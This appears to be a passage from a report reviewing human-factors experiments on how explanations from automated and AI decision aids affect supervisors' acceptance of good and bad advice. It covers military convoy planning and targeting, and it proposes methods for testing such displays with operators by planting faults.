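They also describe an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to follow its advice uncritically than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them simply disagreed whenever confidence was low, so they also rejected good advice.

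### A task where explanations made no difference

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, used a task in which evidence builds up over time, as it does for a supervisor watching a mission. Participants steered a ship on a simplified radar screen among six other moving ships. One of the six was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its movements. About a quarter of every ship's moves were in a random direction, so people had to watch several moves to find a pattern.

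The researchers recruited 128 people online and analysed data from 126. Each person did eight trials alone, 16 with an automated aid, and two more alone. People could make between five and 35 moves before answering. From the sixth move of each aided trial, the aid marked in yellow the ship it rated most likely to be hostile. For half the participants, a line of text also gave the reason, for example that the ship had shadowed theirs for 13 of the last 15 moves.

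The coloured ship helped participants identify both the hostile ship and its behaviour. They did so in 75% of aided trials, an improvement that the paper puts at about 25%. They also needed fewer moves, about 16 instead of 20. The explanation did not significantly change their accuracy or number of moves, although people who saw it trusted the aid slightly more (5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0). The researchers did not ask about workload.

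The aid was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its suggestions. They agreed with it in 87% of trials overall and in 71% of the trials in which it was wrong. Patton and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that people were not always following the aid blindly, but people still accepted most of its mistakes. They accepted 74% of them with explanations and 68% without, a difference that could easily be chance, since each participant would have seen only about two mistakes.

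The explanation may have added little to what people could see for themselves. When participants picked the right ship, they also identified its behaviour correctly about 93% of the time, with or without the text. Finding the ship was the hard part, and the colour had already helped with that. People seemed to read the explanation, because they paused longer on the move when it first appeared. The researchers suggest that remembering everyone's past moves may have left participants with too little attention to use the explanation.

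The explanation was also hard to check. Participants on the radar task had to remember the last 15 moves to confirm that a ship had shadowed theirs for 13 of them, whereas participants choosing vehicles could compare the software's figures with a map still on the screen. A replay of the ship's path beside the explanation might have made mistakes easier to spot, though the experiment did not test this.

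The aid did not teach people the task either. They did worse in the last two trials, which they completed without the aid, than they had at the start. Those who had seen explanations were right in 50% of these last trials and the others in 39%, but with only two trials per person, the difference was not significant.

### How consistent the findings are

Reviews have found that showing a system's reasons usually improved how well people and automation performed together, most clearly when people were responding to recommendations. Patton and colleagues summarise these findings from reviews by Bhaskara and colleagues and by van de Merwe and colleagues, and from a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. Bhaskara and colleagues found that showing only an outline of the plan generally did not help. Tatasciore and colleagues add that the reviews often found better accuracy without slower decisions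 or a higher workload.

Patton and colleagues cite several studies in which transparency did not improve performance and one in which it may have made it worse. The reviews' positive conclusion is also about overall performance, which can improve even if people accept as much bad advice as before.

The findings on bad advice are much less consistent:

- Mercado and colleagues found that people rejected more of it when they could see the reasons.
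- The experiments with 75% reliable advice and with 65% or 90% reliable advice found no significant change, and neither did the radar experiment.
- Two earlier vehicle-selection studies by Tatasciore and her colleagues found that more detail improved sensitivity but also made people more inclined to agree. Most of the benefit came from accepting good advice.
- A vehicle-selection experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues found that more detail made people reject less bad advice and judge the advice less accurately overall.

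Several of these studies share authors and use much the same task, so they are not fully independent. They support the claim that explanations help people accept good advice more strongly than the claim that explanations help people reject bad advice. (The difference is one reason to consider showing information without a recommendation, or letting operators choose how much to see.)

Gegoff and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated swarm of vehicles that supports the same conclusion. Transparency made people's use of advice more accurate. But people accepted more bad advice when the automation was 90% reliable than when it was 70% reliable, and transparency did not change the size of that effect.

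The participants were also very different from the people who would supervise an AI planner. Most participants in the two vehicle experiments above were students of about 20, and those in the radar experiment were members of the public working online. An air battle manager might catch some mistakes from their own knowledge of weapons and sensors, whatever the display shows. But experienced people might also trust a familiar planner too much. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger.

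Participants usually took 10 to 20 seconds to choose a vehicle. This is about right for an urgent decision in battle, but a supervisor deciding whether to send a convoy by the ford has half an hour, which would allow a closer check of the reasons. A real plan would also contain far more to check than three figures for each of two vehicles.

The vehicle task also makes rejection unusually easy because it offers only two plans, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation automatically chooses the right plan. On the radar task, a person who rejected the aid's choice still had to pick from five other ships. A military staff that rejects a plan may have to write another, which gives a tired supervisor a reason to accept a doubtful one. Participants in both vehicle experiments also learned after every trial whether the advice had been correct, whereas a headquarters may wait hours for that feedback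 or never get it.

### Willingness to use military AI

Research with military personnel has mostly addressed a different issue. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July 2026, describes how soldiers respond to AI advice about targets. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduced the paper's abstract in August.

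According to the abstract, participants showed algorithmic aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this reluctance and, according to the abstract, encouraged participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what is very probably the same study, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. A University of Haifa project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, lists the same three researchers and a plan to have military personnel assess intelligence about targets from AI or from human analysts. Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers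 than from AI, but that more detailed information removed the difference. He says they found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but that this is one study with clear limitations.

These results suggest that soldiers don't automatically defer to AI, at least in a simulation. They don't show that explanations improved decisions, because a higher approval rate can come from approving more good strikes, more bad ones, or both.

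In the invented case at the start of this section, the supervisor accepted 73 of 100 recommendations without explanations and made 72 right decisions. With explanations, the supervisor accepted 85 and made 80 right decisions. A supervisor who accepted 85 at random would accept about 64 correct recommendations and 21 wrong ones, and make only 68 right decisions. The same increase in acceptance can therefore accompany better or worse decisions.

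Getting people to approve the AI's recommended strikes as often as those recommended by intelligence officers is not necessarily an improvement either. If the AI were less accurate than the officers, people would be right to approve fewer of its strikes. Extra caution about strikes that would harm many civilians may also be good judgement rather than prejudice against machines. Participants could also be approving too many strikes from both sources, even if they approve fewer of the AI's.

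Time pressure may also matter. A passage from the paper, quoted in a reader's comment on the Schneier on Security post, cites reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to identify targets in Gaza. According to those reports, many operators trusted the system so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. That is much more deference than the experiments found. People may behave differently when researchers are watching, and operators who handle thousands of targets may stop examining each one.

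Evidence from military participants is still scarce. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, says that knowledge of how militaries interact with AI is limited. To test whether explanations improve targeting decisions, researchers would need to include strike recommendations they knew to be wrong, with enough information on the screen for a careful officer to find the mistake. They could then compare how many of those strikes officers approved with and without explanations.

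## Choosing how much to explain, and when

Suppose the AI planner recommends the ford while the convoy is still half an hour from checkpoint B. The software could show only "Turn for the ford at B," or it could add the bridge's closing time, the depth of the water, the age of that measurement, the share of simulated runs that succeed, and a comparison with the bridge. It could show all this at once or wait for the supervisor to ask, and some of the explanation could come hours earlier, at the briefing. It could also leave out the recommendation and let the supervisor choose a route from the same facts. Researchers have tested several of these choices, and more explanation has not always been better.

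### A fact that made people less careful

RoboLeader is a software agent that manages a small group of robots for a human supervisor. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with it for the US Army Research Laboratory. In the first, 60 young adults (average age 21) each supervised a convoy made up of their own crewed vehicle, a robot vehicle and a drone. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as fog or heavy traffic, RoboLeader suggested a detour and the participant accepted or rejected it. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats, answered questions from a commander, and read a stream of messages, some meant for other units.

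Each participant made 18 of these decisions over three half-hour missions. Twelve suggestions were right and six were wrong. The commander sent messages confirming some hazards and reporting that others had cleared, so to catch a wrong suggestion, participants had to connect it with the relevant message.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only the suggested detour. The second also saw RoboLeader's reason for the detour. The third saw the detour, the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information behind the reason, such as one, four or six hours. The table gives the average for each group.

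| | Suggestion only | With the reason | With the reason and the age of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Right decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust in RoboLeader, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Giving the reason cut acceptances of wrong suggestions by about two-thirds, but adding the age of the information undid most of that gain. Both differences were statistically significant. Rejections of right suggestions barely changed, so the reason made people better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. This sensitivity, calculated from the group averages, rose from about 1.4 to 2.2 with the reason, then fell to 1.7 when the age was added.

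This is a better result than in most of the vehicle-selection experiments, where people with more detail accepted about as much bad advice as before. Participants may have done better here because RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, which gave them plenty of cause to check it. The task also made a short reason unusually useful, because a participant who saw that RoboLeader's reason was fog knew to look for a message about fog.

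Wright and colleagues conclude that ambiguous information encourages complacency, meaning that people accept a suggestion without enough scrutiny. A four-hour-old report of fog, for example, may or may not still be correct. The researchers also suggest that the extra information had begun to overwhelm people, but the workload ratings don't support this. They did not differ significantly between groups, and were slightly lower when people saw the report's age as well as the reason than when they saw the reason alone. Ambiguity therefore seems the better explanation. The experiment added only one kind of fact, so it doesn't show that all information beyond a reason does harm.

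The finding is hard to apply to the convoy, because hiding the age of the depth measurement would be a mistake. A better message would show what the age means for the decision: "Depth measured 33 minutes ago, before the rain. Trucks cannot cross above 70 centimetres. Ask the engineers for a new reading." This is an inference, since the RoboLeader experiments did not test different ways of presenting the age.

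Participants also gave the lowest usability ratings to the version that led to the fewest wrong acceptances, and trusted it least. A designer relying on those ratings would probably have rejected it.

In the second experiment, participants could see possible hazards on the suggested detour as well as on the original route. This time, giving the reason had little effect on complacency, but adding the age seemed to encourage it again, with poorer performance and quicker decisions. Individual differences also affected the results more than in the first experiment.

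Wright's (2016) doctoral dissertation, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, on which the report is based, compares the two experiments. People who could see hazards on both routes rejected more of RoboLeader's suggestions, whatever explanation they had. They may have rejected more good suggestions as well as bad ones, so this is not in itself an improvement. When participants had the reason for a suggestion but not the age of the information, the extra information on the map made no difference to complacency, trust or situation awareness. A reason may therefore help most when supervisors can't see the relevant facts for themselves.

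### Status, reasons and predictions

Another Army Research Laboratory study compared displays built on the three-level transparency model. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, asked 45 students to monitor a simulated robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. There were 15 students in each group:

- The status group saw icons for the robot's battery, mechanical condition, communications and perception, coloured green, yellow or red.
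- The reasoning group also saw zones on the map that could help or hinder the robot, such as smooth ground or an area where the enemy was jamming radios.
- The prediction group saw all of this, plus the expected state of the robot at the end of the route and how certain the zones were.

During six scenarios, the students answered questions such as which resources were green and which had last fallen. On the four questions that allowed a fair comparison across all the groups, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. A combined test showed a significant effect of the display, but follow-up comparisons showed no significant difference between any two groups. The prediction group did no better than the reasoning group on a longer set of questions. Workload did not differ significantly either.

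Boyce and colleagues left the question of why a resource had fallen out of their main comparison because it was unfair to the status group, whose screen didn't contain the answer. The reasoning group scored 86% on that question and the status group 31%, which shows only that people can read information off a screen when it is there.

When the researchers asked the students which parts of the display had been useful, 11 of the 15 in the reasoning group named the zones. In the prediction group, only three named the zones and 12 named the basic status icons. Nobody named the predictions. The prediction group had the most information, but its members seem to have relied on the simplest part of it.

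Boyce and colleagues say the study is better treated as a pilot because the groups were so small. The students also only watched the robot and answered questions, so a prediction could not help them choose between plans. A supervisor choosing between the bridge and the ford would mainly compare the predicted arrival times.

But some evidence suggests that showing more can help. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues described earlier, adding information about uncertainty helped people reject bad advice. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer vehicle-selection study in which one group of students saw bar graphs of each vehicle's final scores and another saw the same graphs with the calculation shown. The second group made correct decisions faster, taking 15.7 seconds against 19.9, and reported a lower workload, but was not significantly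 more accurate.

The conflict is easier to understand if we ask what each addition let people do. The calculation on the bar graph saved people from doing the sums themselves. Showing the age of RoboLeader's information raised a new question that people had no means of answering. The robot's predicted battery level was irrelevant to anything the students had to do. Before adding an item to a display, a designer should be able to name the decision it would change and say how the supervisor would use it. The number of items, or their level in the transparency model, is a poor guide to whether they will help.

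### Letting the supervisor ask for more

One option is to let supervisors choose how much explanation they see. Supervisors who ask for an explanation presumably want it, and may read it more carefully. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), which reports two experiments using the vehicle-selection task and advice that was right 80% of the time.

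In the first experiment, 73 students each made 150 decisions. For 100 of those decisions, the software set the level of detail, half low and half high, in random order. For the other 50, the students had six seconds to look over the mission without the advice, then rated its difficulty and chose a level. The researchers labelled each mission low or high risk, and a mistake on a high-risk mission cost the student more of a cash bonus.

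The students chose the detailed display on only 39% of missions, although it carried no penalty and appeared immediately. Twelve never chose it and four always did. They tended to choose it for missions they had rated as harder, with an average difficulty of 5.5 out of 10 compared with 3.9 for the rest. Risk made no significant difference to their choice. They chose it on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones.

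Being able to choose did not help the students use the advice better. They accepted 91% of the good advice when they could choose, compared with 92% with the detailed display and 88% with the simple one. Neither the amount of bad advice they rejected nor their sensitivity changed significantly. They also reported a higher workload after the missions on which they could choose, perhaps because choosing was a small extra task.

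The detailed display had not improved sensitivity in this experiment either, so there may have been no benefit to gain from choosing it. Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that the six-second preview or the constant switching between displays was the cause. They removed both for a second experiment with 88 new students, who each did 50 missions with the simple display, 50 with the detailed one and 50 with a choice. In the choice missions, the display started simple and students could click to add the detail at any time.

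The students clicked to see more on 43% of missions. Twenty-one never clicked, and 12 clicked every time. Again, they did not use the advice significantly more accurately when they had the choice than with either fixed display. They trusted the software more with the choice than with the simple display, and this time their workload did not rise significantly.

People requested the detail mostly on hard missions, where they would make more mistakes anyway, so comparing missions with and without a request would be misleading. These results don't show that the detail was useless when people asked for it, or that they asked too rarely. In an earlier study described by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants who could request extra information decided faster than those who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. They requested it on 68% of trials.

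For an AI planner, the most worrying result is the difference of only three points between low-risk and high-risk missions. If higher stakes don't prompt people to look further, an explanation shown only when someone presses a button may go unread on the mission where it matters most. Officers might behave differently, since a crew's lives are a much stronger incentive than a student's bonus. But a bad plan could look easy to officers too, as the students' difficulty ratings hint. A supervisor who saw nothing difficult about using the infrared weapon in cloudy weather would have had no reason to ask about it.

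Suppose a supervisor opens the reasons for 41% of recommendations, the average across the two experiments, and does so no more often when the recommendation is wrong. The supervisor would then judge about 59 of every 100 wrong recommendations without seeing the reasons. Designers could reduce this number by having the display open the reasons automatically for decisions that endanger people or are hard to reverse, and letting the supervisor choose when to open the rest. The officers who tested the ship-steering software wanted to choose the comparison themselves, and they still could under this arrangement.

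Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled their two experiments with four earlier ones from the same research programme. On average, people with the detailed display accepted more good advice, decided faster, and reported a lower workload and greater trust. They did not reject more bad advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the software. The pooled result is more reliable than any single experiment's, though all six used much the same task.

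### Giving information without advice

A more drastic option is to remove the recommendation. The planner would show when the convoy would arrive by each route and what could go wrong, and the supervisor would choose. People who have to decide for themselves may study the information more closely. The submarine experiment described at the start offers some support for this, since people in it coped better with incorrect information than with wrong recommendations.

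Gegoff and colleagues tested it directly with 142 students. One group had only the map and the basic figures. The other two had the bar graphs described above, one with the calculations and one without. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without, and had up to a minute for each. The software recommended the right vehicle 82.5% of the time. After each choice, students with the graphs said whether the information on them was accurate.

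Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without, and they were faster with one (16.1 seconds against 17.4). Adding the graphs improved accuracy significantly only when there was a recommendation, although the researchers had predicted that the graphs would help more without one.

The evidence for that last contrast is limited. The graphs had a significant effect in only one of the two conditions, but the difference between the two effects was not itself significant. The experiment doesn't support the idea that information works better alone, nor does it establish that information is useless without advice.

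There was a little evidence that people look harder when they have to decide for themselves. Students correctly judged whether the graphs were accurate on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. When there was no recommendation, students who had the graphs also reported a higher workload than students who didn't, which fits the idea that they were working harder.

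The students were right 85% of the time without the software's recommendation and 89% of the time with it, even though the software alone was right 82.5% of the time. The recommendation presumably helped because the students and the software made different mistakes.

These overall figures don't show whether removing the recommendation prevents the worst mistakes. Preventing them might justify a loss of four points. A fair test would use only the missions where the software would have recommended the wrong vehicle, and compare how often people chose that vehicle with and without its advice.

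Removing the recommendation would also be harder with a real planner. The vehicle task always offered two vehicles, but a planner that searches thousands of routes has to pick a few to show, and that choice already favours some routes over others. If the software never displays the option of keeping the bridge open for five more minutes, the supervisor may not think of it, whether or not the software recommends a route.

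### Showing the situation instead of the reasoning

Designers can also show the supervisor the facts the planner used, without explaining its reasoning. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared this shared context with explanations of individual recommendations. Their data came from 180 people, recruited online, who used an imperfect recommender system to choose a trajectory for entry, descent and landing.

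Some people saw only the software's recommendation. Others also saw information about the conditions for the decision, a one-sentence explanation, or both. The explanation always supported the recommendation, even when the recommendation was wrong. In those cases, it cited two or three measures that contradicted the recommendation or were ambiguous, so a careful reader had some chance of noticing the error.

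People agreed with the software's suggestions about equally often with either kind of help. But those who saw the context were less likely to rely on the software too much and better at identifying the conditions in which it made mistakes. Both kinds of help made people more confident in their own decisions, and both raised mental demand by a similar amount.

Knowing where a planner goes wrong is more useful than catching one error, because a supervisor can use that knowledge on the next mission. However, the researchers recruited new participants for the two groups that saw explanations and took the data for people with only the context, and for people with no help, from their earlier experiments. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the people rather than the displays.

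For the convoy, sharing context would mean showing the supervisor the bridge's closing time, the latest depth of the ford, the rainfall and the battalion's deadline, perhaps before the planner makes its recommendation. The supervisor could then judge the recommendation against their own view of the problem. This is an advantage with language models because it does not require a faithful account of how the model chose the ford.

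Srivastava and Feigh showed people information that the software was using. Shared context can reveal facts that the planner lacks only if some of it comes from elsewhere, such as the weather officer's report.

It is also unclear how much seeing the situation first matters. The six-second preview in the first experiment on choosing the level of detail may have given people some of the information that the detailed display provides. A busy supervisor may not have even six seconds for a preview.

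### Before, during and after the mission

Miller proposes moving explanation out of the mission and into training, briefings and debriefs, when supervisors have more attention to spare.

For the convoy, the supervisor could learn in training how the planner trades speed against risk and which facts it does not take into account. At the briefing, the staff would agree to switch the convoy to the ford if it was projected to reach the bridge after minute 75. During the mission, the screen would need to show only "Bridge missed by 3 minutes. Switching to the ford, as briefed." Afterwards, the staff would compare the predicted and actual arrival times and check whether the planner had the correct water depth.

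The live message can be this short because the supervisor already knows the rule behind it. Knowing the rule also makes the supervisor more likely to notice a change of plan that doesn't follow it.

The proposal rests on an argument about workload, and experiments support it only indirectly. A direct test would give some supervisors the reasons at the briefing and others the same reasons during the mission. None of the experiments on RoboLeader, vehicle selection or landing trajectories did this.

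The best support for including explanations in training comes from the effects of practice. In the second experiment on choosing the level of detail, students who used the detailed display in their first 50 missions did no better than those who started with the simple one. In the last 50 missions, students with the detailed display were faster and better at telling good advice from bad. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people need practice to work out how to use the extra information. A supervisor who first sees an explanation format in battle may therefore get little from it.

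Tatasciore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which greater transparency did not offset the loss of accuracy caused by time pressure and competing tasks. This fits Miller's view that the middle of a fight is a poor time to explain things.

Other results suggest that people can use a live explanation if it is short or graphical. Students choosing vehicles used graphs within 10 to 20 seconds, and RoboLeader's participants benefited from a brief reason while doing several jobs at once. But the RoboLeader simulation paused once a participant acknowledged a suggestion and resumed only after they had decided, so the situation couldn't get worse while they thought, as it could in a battle.

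There is even less evidence on debriefing. Nobody specifically tested the after-mission explanations in Full Spectrum Command, and the explanations in the radar experiment brought no significant benefit once the aid was removed. But the radar explanations appeared during the task, and an unhurried review of mistakes afterwards might teach more.

Preparation can also lead operators to trust a system too much. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned in training to trust their system. A briefing that covers only how a planner succeeds could have the same effect, so it should include cases in which the planner was wrong and show what those cases looked like on the screen. A briefing also cannot cover every situation. If engineers find a cracked support under the bridge and flood water over the ford, the agreed rule no longer helps, and the supervisor needs the planner's reasons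 at that moment.

### Matching the choice to the situation

The table applies these findings to different situations. "Seconds" means less than about a minute, and "cost" means the cost of accepting a wrong plan. Most of the experiments involved quick decisions about problems participants had already practised, so the entries for unfamiliar cases and longer decisions are mainly inferences.

| Time available | Case | Cost | What to provide | Basis |
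|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Routine | Low | A recommendation with its reasons in icons or graphs | Experiment: the pooled results of Tatasciore and colleagues show faster decisions and more good advice accepted |
| Seconds | Routine | High | A recommendation with one specific reason, shown automatically, that the supervisor can check against another source | Experiment for the reason (Wright and colleagues); inference for showing it automatically |
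| Seconds | Unfamiliar | Low | A recommendation marked as unfamiliar, with an easy way to reverse it | Inference |
| Seconds | Unfamiliar | High | A fallback that the staff agreed at the briefing | Inference, from Miller's argument about workload |
| Minutes | Routine | Low | A recommendation with a one-line reason, and more detail on request | Inference: letting students choose did not significantly reduce accuracy, but they had 30 seconds at most |
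| Minutes | Routine | High | The reasons, assumptions and source reports, without waiting for a request | Inference: higher risk did not make students ask for more |
| Minutes | Unfamiliar | Low | The facts of the situation, then a recommendation and its reason | Experiment for showing the facts (Srivastava and Feigh); inference for the order and the unfamiliar case |
| Minutes | Unfamiliar | High | The facts of the situation, then a comparison of several plans, with a check against information the planner doesn't have | Experiment for showing the facts; inference for the rest |

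## Testing the display and explanations with operators

Much of the advice about when and how much to explain is inferred from experiments on students. To find out whether it holds for a particular AI planner, a staff has to test the planner's display with the people who will use it. The best way is to run ordinary missions and occasionally plant a fault, so the evaluator knows what the operator should have noticed and how long they had to notice it.

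### Choosing and training the operators

Test participants should be people who would do the job, such as air battle managers or a battalion's staff. Students lack the knowledge to reject a plan because of, for example, how an infrared sensor behaves in cloud. The group should include both newcomers and veterans, because they may miss different things.

Each operator trains on one version of the display until they pass a test on how it works. All operators need the same amount of practice with the planner, or differences in practice will affect the results. The training should include missions in which the planner was wrong, but not the faults used in the evaluation. The evaluator should tell operators that the planner and its data can fail, without saying how often or in what way.

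### Planting the faults

The faults in the table involve the ammunition convoy from earlier, which should be only one of many units on the screen. The last useful moment is based on the assumption that an order takes five minutes to reach the drivers.

| Fault | What happens | Last useful moment |
|---|---|---|
| A late unit | The convoy reaches checkpoint A at minute 38 and will miss the bridge | Minute 63, while it can still turn for the ford at B |
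| A broken assumption | The plan uses the ford. At minute 40 engineers report 80 centimetres of water, and the planner keeps using 60 | Minute 55, while the convoy can still take the bridge |
| A wrong recommendation with a convincing explanation | The planner sends the late convoy to the bridge, "seven minutes before it closes at minute 85". The engineers' report gives minute 75 | Minute 63 |
| A silent alert system | The convoy is late, but the monitoring software stopped receiving positions at minute 20 and gives no alert | Minute 63 |
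| A plan that no longer serves the goal | The convoy is on time, but at minute 35 the battalion gets orders to withdraw across the river | Minute 65, before the convoy crosses |

Experts who did not design the aid should first check that a careful operator could find each fault from the information available. Before anyone takes the test, they should also agree on the last moment when finding each fault would still be useful.

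Each operator might run eight missions, two of them with a fault, and the first fault should come no earlier than the third mission. Faults would still be more common than in most real operations, so operators will probably be more alert than they would be at work. The ordinary missions need some harmless surprises, such as a convoy that is four minutes late, and some correct recommendations with clumsy explanations. Without these, an operator could score perfectly by objecting to anything that looked odd.

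An AI planner may give two operators different plans for the same problem, so the evaluator can keep the test fair by recording the planner's output once and replaying it to everyone. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to create faults for tests of software agents that pass work to each other: altering a correct output from a clean run, and replaying a failure from an earlier trial. Both would also work in tests with operators. Replayed failures are more realistic, but altered outputs let the evaluator choose how hard the fault is to spot. A few live missions are still worth running, because a recording can't respond when the operator asks for another plan.

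### Choosing what to compare

The main comparison is between the full aid and the display that operators use now. If the full aid does better, the evaluator still won't know which part helped, a problem with the TADMUS and RAPTOR evaluations. Each of the other groups should therefore use the full aid with a different component removed, such as the alerts, the projected arrival times or the explanations.

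Testing every version on every fault would take too many people, so it makes sense to test each component on the fault it is supposed to catch. A version without explanations is most useful as a comparison when the AI makes a wrong recommendation. When the alert system fails to report a late convoy, the useful comparison is between its users and people who never had alerts. If the people without alerts notice the delay sooner, the system's users have learned to wait for a signal.

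### What to count

An operator has detected a fault when they name it or give an order that makes sense only if they have noticed it. The evaluator should also ask operators for their reasons, since someone who rejects the bridge because they prefer fords has made the right decision by luck.

The share of operators who detect the fault before the last useful moment is a better main result than the average detection time. Detection time means little without the time left to act. An operator who notices the late convoy at minute 50 has taken 12 minutes and has 13 left. Averages can also mislead because they leave out operators who never notice the fault. Suppose nine out of ten operators with one display notice the convoy, after 12 minutes on average, while five out of ten with another display notice it after six minutes. The second display looks faster, but half of its operators missed the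 fault.

The evaluator should report how many times per hour operators intervene needlessly in ordinary missions, and how often they follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. The NASA Task Load Index, a common measure of workload, averages six ratings out of 100 that operators give after a mission: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

### Measuring situation awareness

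Detection rates show that an operator missed a fault but not why. The operator may never have seen the engineers' report, or may have seen it without connecting it with the bridge. Three common methods measure situation awareness directly.

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the evaluator freezes the simulation at moments the operator can't predict and hides the screens. The operator answers questions at each level of awareness, and the evaluator compares the answers with the simulation's record. For the convoy, the questions could be where it is, whether it still has any slack, and when it will reach the bridge. SAGAT measures what the operator knows without looking at the screens, so an operator who has forgotten the fuel level but could find it in a second gets no credit. It can also miss problems the evaluator didn't think to ask about.

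In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), operators answer questions while the mission continues and the screens stay visible. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts the question when ready. The delay before accepting indicates workload, and the time taken to answer indicates awareness, on the theory that a well-informed person either knows the answer or knows where to look. But a slow answer can also come from a cluttered screen. The questions also add to the operator's work and can draw attention to something the operator had overlooked.

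Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis compared SAGAT and SPAM. The two methods predicted performance about equally well, but SAGAT was more likely to detect differences between test conditions. Endsley found little support for the usual objections that SAGAT relies too much on memory and disrupts the task, whereas SPAM's questions sometimes affected workload or performance. She invented SAGAT, so she has an interest in the result, but the studies she pooled came from many research groups.

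Self-rating is the easiest method. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had available, and how well they understood the situation. Self-rating doesn't interrupt the operators' task, but they can't report what they don't know they missed. The officers in the RAPTOR test, for example, overestimated their own accuracy.

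Any question about when the convoy will reach the bridge alerts the operator to the planted fault. Evaluators should therefore ask SAGAT or SPAM questions in missions without a planted fault, or wait until noticing the fault would no longer help.

### The US Army's aviation study

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) used both SAGAT and SART in an Army experiment, reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They tested 24 qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. The aviators did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target, and balancing fuel between tanks. Software could take over any of the jobs, and the researchers set it to perform at about 80% (85% for the circle).

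Each aviator did four ten-minute sessions. In two, a "transparent" panel showed the software's estimate of their workload and the thresholds at which it would step in. The other two used an "opaque" display without the panel. The researchers also varied whether the software suggested taking over a job and let the aviator decide (a voluntary handoff) or took over automatically (a forced handoff). The table gives some of the averages.

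| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAGAT projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| SART understanding (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| NASA workload rating (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

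SAGAT scores differed significantly between conditions, but none of the SART self-ratings did. An evaluator who relied on SART would have concluded that the design did not affect awareness.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and that opaque displays improved comprehension and projection. They recommend opaque displays by default, with voluntary handoffs. Their averages only partly support these conclusions, and the case for hiding the panel is weak. Comprehension was better without the panel, but projection was much better with it, and the workload ratings barely differed. Among the individual workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly, and both were higher with the panel. The researchers had reversed the signs of these scores so that a higher number would mean more workload, and they may have misread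 the direction afterwards.

Voluntary handoffs had a clearer benefit for comprehension, but one of the sample questions was which jobs the software had recently taken over, which is easier to answer for someone who approved each handoff.

With voluntary handoffs, aviators also spent less time looking at the fuel job while the software was doing it. The researchers counted this as greater trust. It could equally be complacency, since the software was far from perfect and the study did not measure whether aviators caught its mistakes. Had the researchers planted faults, it would have been easier to distinguish trust from complacency.

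### How many operators a test needs

Suppose 30 operators each face one planted fault and all of them catch it. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

Operators could therefore be missing almost one fault in ten. To show that the miss rate is no higher than 1%, the evaluator needs:

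0.99^n = 0.05, so n = log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1

Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no misses, or 473 with one. When there are no misses, three divided by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the 95% upper limit on the miss rate.

Trials by the same person are not independent, so ten operators who do 30 trials each provide weaker evidence than 300 operators who do one each. Suppose one operator in ten never checks the age of a water measurement and so always misses that fault, while everyone else always catches it. The true miss rate is 10%. A group of ten has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of including nobody like this, in which case the evaluator would see 300 successes in a row and conclude that the miss rate was below 1%. With 300 different operators, the chance of making this mistake would be practically zero.

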